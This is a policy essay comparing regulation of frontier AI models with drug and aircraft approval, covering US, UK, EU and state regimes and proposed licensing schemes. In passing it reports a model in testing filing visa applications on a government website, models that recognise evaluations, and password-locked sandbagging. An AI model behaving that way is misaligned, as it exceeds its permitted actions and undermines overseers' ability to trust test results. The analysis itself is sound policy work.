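Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. They told the companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. No one could withdraw these models after release.

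By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have already seen the rules. Secrecy may also reduce the government's access, because firms that received no briefing may hesitate to join a review they know little about. The framework was still secret in mid-October.

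In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

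UK AISI had no legal power to counter the request, since its access depends on agreements with the companies. Europe's drug regulator is in a much stronger position, because a company must give the EMA its data before it can sell a drug in Europe, even if the American government asked it to let the FDA look first.

On 9 October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix the problems. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for not reporting (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

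The task force adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and began a 120-day period that ends around mid-February 2027. On 12 November it discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). The 2015 law that supports sharing such information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). None of this gave officials a new right to test a model before release.

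### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". In a fuller version of the argument for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works, Conner says that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard, helps choose the early users and influences the release date, and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to anyone who declines.

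Critics on the other side of politics use nearly the same words. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had really set up an involuntary approval system. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who describes a system of "soft compliance" in which companies can't refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

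The description seems fair for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from 12 June, regardless of what section 3(c) said. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public, but it could not restore the model until the Commerce Department lifted its order. OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration agreed to it. The description fits the wider market less well, because developers of open models face no review and the clearest evidence comes from a few weeks in June and July.

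The comparison with drugs also fails on evidence. The American government has shown that it can stop an AI model, but not that it can require tests. It stopped Fable 5 after weeks of cooperation in which, by Anthropic's account, the US government, UK AISI and others had tested the model's safeguards. Officials could not require Anthropic to run a particular test or produce its full records. Nor could Anthropic win permission by meeting a known standard, whereas a drug company can find out what the FDA expects before it starts a trial. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

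### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal right of access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means.

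The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access.

These powers mostly apply after release. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks at about the time of release, so officials see documents but have no routine period to examine the model on their own. The powers were only four months old in early December, so it was not yet clear how the Commission would treat a developer that refused to comply.

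The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty matters because a regulator can't use its other powers on a danger it doesn't know about. The FAA, for example, had ample power to investigate MCAS but didn't know about the danger. The paper also warns that the duty depends heavily on how officials define a serious incident.

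### What the American states can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries may cover unreleased models, so they are the closest the law comes to giving the state access before release. But developers write the summaries, and state officials have no right to test the models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

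New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This act too gives officials documents and incident reports rather than access to the model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may therefore see things that California and New York officials can't. But the audits aren't tied to model releases, so a developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits.

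| Regime | Can officials demand access before release? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Yes, to trial records, factories and samples | The trial waits or the drug stays off the market |
| US airliners | Yes, including flights by FAA pilots | No type certificate |
| US federal AI framework | No | No stated penalty, but the government has used export controls |
| UK AISI | No | No legal penalty |
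| EU AI Act | Generally only after release | A fine, and possibly restriction or withdrawal |
| California and New York AI laws | No | Not applicable, though missing documents or reports can bring fines |

### How much access is possible without a veto

Voluntary access can be quite deep, as METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI showed. But the company decides when it happens and what it covers, and the September request to hold models back from Britain showed that a third party can also interrupt it.

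A legal duty backed by fines would probably be enough for test records, because the records still exist months later and a regulator that wins a dispute can still get them. Fines work less well for testing before release, because a penalty a year later cannot restore the weeks of testing lost. Small fines may not deter developers either. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the New York threshold, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so it might prefer a $1 million fine to holding a model back for four weeks. The European maximum is a more serious threat, at $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

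The FDA's rules treat a refusal of access and an unsafe drug as separate grounds for rejecting an application. A legislature could adopt only the first ground for AI, as a middle option between a fine and full approval. The developer could not release a covered model until testers had received the model and the records listed in the law, and had kept working access for a fixed period. The developer could then release the model, whatever the testers had found. Officials would need to judge only whether the access was complete, which is much easier than judging whether the model is safe.

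This form of compulsory access seems the easiest to transfer to frontier AI. It would still need a clear list of what the developer must supply and a short deadline for officials to say what is missing, or they could hold up a model indefinitely by calling the file incomplete. A refusal would also have to block substantial internal use, since a developer could otherwise run the model inside the company for months without letting anyone test it.

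This rule would not put the burden of proof on the developer. When Apollo decided that it could not learn much about Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial new experiments, Anthropic was free to release the model, and under an access rule it would still be free to do so once the period had ended. Under drug law, too little information to judge safety is grounds for refusing approval. Only a veto over the product itself gives the developer that kind of reason to resolve testers' doubts.

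A veto can also reduce access if sharing information remains voluntary. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI that could lead to enforcement, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. Drug companies have the same incentive to withhold information, but the law specifies what they must submit, and hiding a trial with bad results is a violation.

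### What published criteria and appeals would add

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration to ask which standards make a model a national security risk, which law authorised the export orders, which agencies decide and what recourse companies have (Fortune, 2026). A drug company could answer the equivalent of all four questions about its own product from public documents.

Published criteria would let a developer test for the relevant danger before officials do and make it harder for officials to favour one company over another. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases, in which a government secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. Outsiders would struggle to detect either under a secret framework.

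The argument for classifying the benchmark is that publishing its details could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Both problems come more from publishing the test questions than from publishing the rule. The government could keep the questions secret but publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and how severe a weakness must be to justify a shutdown. The Atlantic Council proposes roughly this approach.

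For emergencies, the Atlantic Council wants officials to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would make the technical finding and the export-control office would enforce it. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have helped it. The written finding would have helped more, because Anthropic could have answered it point by point instead of guessing what the government had seen.

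An appeal is useful only if it is fast. Under a procedure like the FAA's, an independent board could have ruled within about a week of the order on whether there was an emergency. The board might have agreed with the government, and Fable 5 would then have stayed offline. Anthropic has said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and set out in law, so even that ruling would have come from the kind of process it asked for.

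## How AI models differ from drugs and aircraft, and the approval schemes proposed for them

An AI regulator with the legal right to examine a model and veto its release would still face problems that drug and aircraft regulators mostly avoid. Some make it hard to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These weaken the case for requiring approval but not the case for giving testers access, since testers only need to examine the model. Others make the testers' evidence incomplete or misleading, and more access of the usual kind does not solve them.

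Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug approval depends on:

- The regulator can identify the thing it regulates, which for a drug is usually a molecule.
- It knows which firms develop such products.
- Tests exist that can detect and measure the main risks.
- The regulator can tell when a firm is running a test.
- Firms cannot easily develop or sell a product in secret.
- The industry has few enough firms to supervise, and professions such as medicine help to enforce the rules.

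They doubted in 2024 that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought that it might do so later.

### A product with no stated use

A drug company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease, and an airliner's type certificate sets limits on speed, weight and other matters. A general-purpose AI model has no such boundaries. One customer uses it to draft contracts and another to search software for security flaws, and the developer cannot foresee every use.

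Regulators can approve a product that has a wide range of uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of general software for dispensing drugs, which can be approved in advance because experts agree on how it could hurt people and every route to harm starts with the product's distribution. An AI model's risks, by contrast, can have several sources. If criminals use a model to write code for stealing personal information, the danger may come from the training that taught it to program, from the release that gave them access to it, or from an application that another company built on it.

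*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, concludes that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models underneath them. A regulator can check whether a product that sorts patients by urgency is safe and accurate, but it may be unable to list in advance all the harms a general model could cause. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for general models.

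However, a regulator that looked only at applications would miss some of the worst dangers. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* points out that a thief can steal a newly trained model, or its developer can use it internally, before anyone has built an application on it. A regulator also does not need to test every use. Testers can work from a short list of abilities that are dangerous whatever most customers do with the model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Drug approval does not cover every use either, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never reviewed.

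Testers can measure a model's hacking ability without knowing who its customers will be, but an official who declares the whole model safe also has to consider harms that nobody listed in advance.

### Tests without agreed thresholds

Aviation rules often state what counts as a pass. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit expected casualties to 0.0001 for falling debris, toxic release and blast combined. AI regulators have no comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster.

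Carpenter and Ezell attribute much of this gap to experience. Doctors have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, so reviewers know what to look for, how to measure it and what tends to happen to the patients. For AI, experts may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, and there may be others they have not thought of at all. Financial regulators ran into this problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

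Running more tests only partly helps. If a harm never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, since at that rate there would be a 95% chance of at least one case. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no liver failures therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. An AI tester could run 300,000 prompts and, if none produced the harm, get a limit of 1 in 100,000. But each limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. The patients in a trial have the same disease as the drug's future users, while the testers' prompts may be unlike what a determined attacker later tries.

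Drug approval also began without today's measures. In some fields, the FDA now approves most new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth or blood sugar, which researchers can measure sooner than deaths. Scientists developed these measures over many years, partly because regulators needed them. Until AI has comparable measures, a regulator could require developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, an approach that Salvador discusses. The regulator would still have to specify what level of risk is unacceptable, regardless of the cost of reducing it.

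The FDA also weighs a drug's harms against its benefits. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on harms and that good evidence of specific benefits is lacking. This gap matters if a regulator can veto a model, because blocking a useful one deprives people of its benefits. Testers can gather evidence without deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, and comparable results from many models would help a regulator set thresholds later.

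### Models that recognise a test

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently during testing. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. According to *Certified Safe*, the company gave regulators false or incomplete explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them about the software.

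Volkswagen's engineers designed that software to cheat, but an AI model may learn to behave well under test without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024. It became harder to dismiss in 2026, when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and the model's output often mentioned being evaluated. Astra's clean results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although the tests do not prove that it behaved better because it recognised them. A dishonest developer could also hide a model's abilities deliberately, since researchers have shown how to train a model to seem less capable unless the prompt contains a password.

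Researchers found Volkswagen's high emissions by measuring cars on the road, which suggests a remedy for AI testing. Testers can similarly use records of a model's ordinary use, or examine its reasoning and internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is conclusive, and testers who see only an unreleased model's answers can't use any of them. Test recognition is therefore a problem for the most common form of access as well as for approval. Giving testers another month to prompt the model would mostly produce more results that are equally doubtful.

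Access itself is also weaker when developers run tests without recording them. Drug companies also fail to deliver evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. But those commitments were on record, so the unfulfilled ones could be counted.

### Changes after approval

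Drugs and aircraft also change after approval. The FDA sorts changes to a drug or its manufacture by how much harm they could do:

- The company describes a minor change in its next annual report.
- For a moderate change, it files a supplement to its application and can usually sell the changed drug 30 days later unless the FDA objects. It can make some changes at once, such as strengthening a warning on the label.
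- For a major change, such as most changes to the drug's formula, it must wait for approval.

Aviation has similar rules for design changes. A minor change, which has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, goes through a simplified procedure. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply new evidence and get its type certificate amended. If the new design would need an almost complete investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. Another company that wants to make a major change to the design, for example to turn passenger jets into freighters, needs a supplemental type certificate for its alterations.

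AI developers change their models' training, filters, instructions and tools after release, and customers add their own software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these changes make it unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. The changes also make it hard to combine evidence, because an incident with one version may be weak evidence about another. The FDA, by contrast, can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule.

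Two of the proposals for AI adapt the older rules. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that plans to fix a weakness through further training would notify the regulator and would normally keep the model online while testers repeat a sample of the original tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers, and companies that build on their models, to describe foreseeable changes in advance, as makers of medical software do for the FDA. It also warns that companies may report too little, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

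The FDA's categories work because chemists can often predict which changes matter and then measure the result. AI developers have more trouble doing this, so an AI regulator would need results from a short set of tests before it could classify a change.

The supplemental type certificate could work well for companies that fine-tune someone else's AI model and sell the result. It would not cover private users who alter a downloaded copy. For the rest of the market, frequent changes to models are mainly a reason not to treat approval as a single event. They also mean that testers need access both before and after release.

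### Internal use and open weights

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but an unreleased AI model can do damage if someone steals it or the developer's staff use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should approve large training runs, or the data centres that host them, as well as releases. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it would probably notice the training run.

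Using a finished model is harder to detect. Salvador describes a developer that trains a model under supervision, secretly copies it and gives the copy to its own engineers. *Certified Safe* suggests protecting and rewarding employees who report such conduct, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in finance. An approval rule that applies only at the point of sale would not cover internal use, which is a serious objection to such a rule. It is also a reason to give testers access before a model is sold, and METR's work on internal models at four companies in 2026 showed that this is possible.

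A model is hard to recall once its weights have been openly released. A drug recall misses some tablets that patients keep at home, but those patients cannot make more. Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely, change it and pass it on. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that hosting platforms remove models that have shown serious risks. This would slow new downloads but would not affect copies already downloaded.

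Testing before release is more valuable when a model's weights will be made public, because the release cannot be reversed. Once the weights are public, outside researchers have full white-box access, but the developer can no longer act on what they find. Approving such a release also calls for more caution than approving an online service, because the regulator could not withdraw the model if its decision turned out to be wrong.

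A national regulator also has no control over weights that a foreign developer publishes abroad. Carpenter and Ezell consider international coordination far more important for AI than for drugs. Europe's drug rules were once weaker than the American ones but moved towards them over time, which is one encouraging precedent.

### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approving AI models the way drugs are approved. One is enforcing test requirements and limits on development and release. The other, perhaps more important, is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not reject approval regulation, but they conclude that the conditions for it to be effective may not exist yet.

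One proposal is to learn from lighter rules before requiring approval. A 1906 American law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but gave it no veto over new ones. The government gained that veto only decades later, after advances in pharmacology and statistics as well as public crises. For AI, registration, reporting duties and incident databases could similarly help regulators learn which definitions work, which tests predict real problems and how companies evade the rules.

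The plan's weakness, they acknowledge, is that the worst harms may happen before regulators have learned enough, and may be hard to recover from. Access is useful under either view because it gives officials the experience that a gradual approach needs and some chance of noticing a severe danger in the meantime.

### A scheme modelled on the FAA

*Certified Safe* takes a less gradual approach and proposes a full licensing process based mainly on aircraft certification. The process would cover models that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold Salvador took from the 2023 executive order. A new agency, the Federal AI Administration, would make a decision at each phase.

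| Phase | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computing power it will use | Whether the scheme covers the model |
| Before training | The design, a timeline, predictions of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from checkpoints, and a plan for showing compliance | Which requirements the model must meet, and whether to pause training |
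| Compliance testing | The final model, its test results and an argument for its safety | Whether the model meets every requirement |
| After release | Incident reports and further test results | Whether to suspend or revoke permission |

The most original part of the scheme is that, before training, the developer predicts how well the model will perform at each checkpoint, within a stated range. If the results fall outside that range, the developer has to revise its later estimates. The agency can pause training if the model is becoming much more capable than predicted. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because overestimating the model's capabilities would oblige it to pay for unnecessary precautions and underestimating them would risk a pause.

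While the model is still being trained, the agency and the developer agree on the certification basis and the tests. The agency later repeats a sample of those tests with white-box access, and it can keep secret which tests it chose, much as the FAA does. A successful developer receives a "model deployment card", which states where and how it may use the model. Any other use is illegal, even inside the company.

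Salvador lists 13 challenges to the scheme and rates five of them "deep", meaning that they need much more work before it could succeed:

- Developers may secretly use an unapproved model or substitute one for the approved version.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements.
- Tests may be unable to show that a model meets each requirement.
- The computing threshold will become outdated.
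- The process may slow American developers too much, including in competition with China.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that the list of ways an AI model might fail is incomplete. Aviation regulators can anticipate a failure and write a rule for it. For instance, a flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit in case both pilots collapse. This works because most causes of accidents are familiar. Even so, the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. The first certification basis for an AI model might consist almost entirely of special conditions.

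The threshold would go out of date quickly. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the original performance after three years with about one twenty-third of the computing power. Models as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover would then fall below it. Lowering it would bring in many more developers, because training to the original level will cost less than $100,000 before 2030, according to a forecast Salvador also cites.

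The scheme also assumes that developers release a new generation every one to two years, so the agency would handle only a few projects at once. By September 2026, David Sacks was saying that new models came out every two months. At that pace, the agency would need to treat most releases as changes to an approved model, and would depend heavily on recognising which releases were more than changes.

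Most of these difficulties concern the final judgement. Even without that judgement, the scheme would give officials early notice of large training runs, predictions to compare with results, and a right to repeat the developer's tests. Secret use and model substitution would remain obstacles, because inspectors cannot examine a model they do not know about.

### Gates that begin with disclosure

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes introducing approval in stages. Developers would need approval just before making a model widely available, and would submit their own test results and those of outside auditors. At first, the regulator would demand extensive disclosure but set fairly light conditions for approval. It would introduce fixed thresholds once international testing standards were agreed.

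Until then, the institute would put the burden of proof on developers. With no thresholds set, a developer would have to prove that its model is safe without knowing what proof the regulator will accept, and the regulator would have broad discretion to refuse. Early approval would be fairer if the regulator checked only that the developer had run specified tests and disclosed the results.

High-risk uses would have to pass a second gate. If an energy company wanted to use a general model to run part of a power grid, the energy regulator would review that use, but more quickly because the model had already passed the first gate. This partly answers the objection that a general model has no stated use, since each regulator would judge only the uses it understands. The institute also suggests releasing models whose risks are uncertain to a small group first, much as a drug trial exposes few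 people to a drug before it goes on sale.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It values drug approval largely for the knowledge it creates. According to the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute sees a similar opportunity in AI, where companies often gain from keeping their systems obscure. It attributes the FDA's influence to its control over market entry, and argues that fines are a weaker tool because large technology companies can treat them as a normal expense.

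The argument is persuasive for evidence that developers could produce but currently have little reason to. Requiring them to run and record particular tests could secure some of that evidence without a veto. A veto would also give them a reason to investigate questions nobody had specified. Neither measure would guarantee the evidence where the scientific methods for producing it are missing. Drug companies had clinical trials, while researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers.

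### Delay, free speech and the advantage of large firms

Sacks warned at the G20 meeting that new models would wait in a long queue. This objection is strongest against approval with no fixed end date, because a regulator that must be satisfied before release can always ask for one more test, and officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they delayed. *Certified Safe* replies that approval gets faster with practice, since the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But that took four decades, and AI developers probably could not wait that long for a similar improvement. The objection is much weaker against access for a fixed period of a few weeks.

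In the United States, licensing AI models could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before publishing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again.

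If courts treated the release of a model as speech, the burden of proof would be a major difficulty for an approval scheme like the one for drugs, which puts that burden on the company. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was not protected speech, and required a court to decide promptly.

The free-speech objection seems weaker for AI models than for films, since officials would be regulating what software can do, such as break into a network, more than the ideas it expresses. It applies more naturally to published weights than to an online service. Marketing a drug triggers FDA regulation, but the AI Now Institute suggests that free-speech concerns may make it preferable to regulate a product's sale instead. A duty to let officials test a model in confidence restricts speech much less than a veto does. That duty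 could still face a challenge if it delayed publication or, as xAI argues about California's training-data law, forced a company to speak.

Licensing also tends to favour companies that are already large. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many products. Salvador notes that companies with more products also tend to get faster approvals and may need less evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests easier rules for small companies with few users, but a model with few users can still be dangerous if one user wants to build a weapon.

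*Certified Safe* rates this problem as "shallow", because only wealthy companies can afford to train models above the threshold and the government could subsidise newcomers. That rating depends on training staying expensive, but the scheme's own forecast is that the cost will fall sharply. The agency would then have to license many small developers or raise the threshold and leave capable models unlicensed. An access rule would also burden small developers, but less, because officials could design, run and pay for many of the tests instead of requiring each company to prove that its model is safe.
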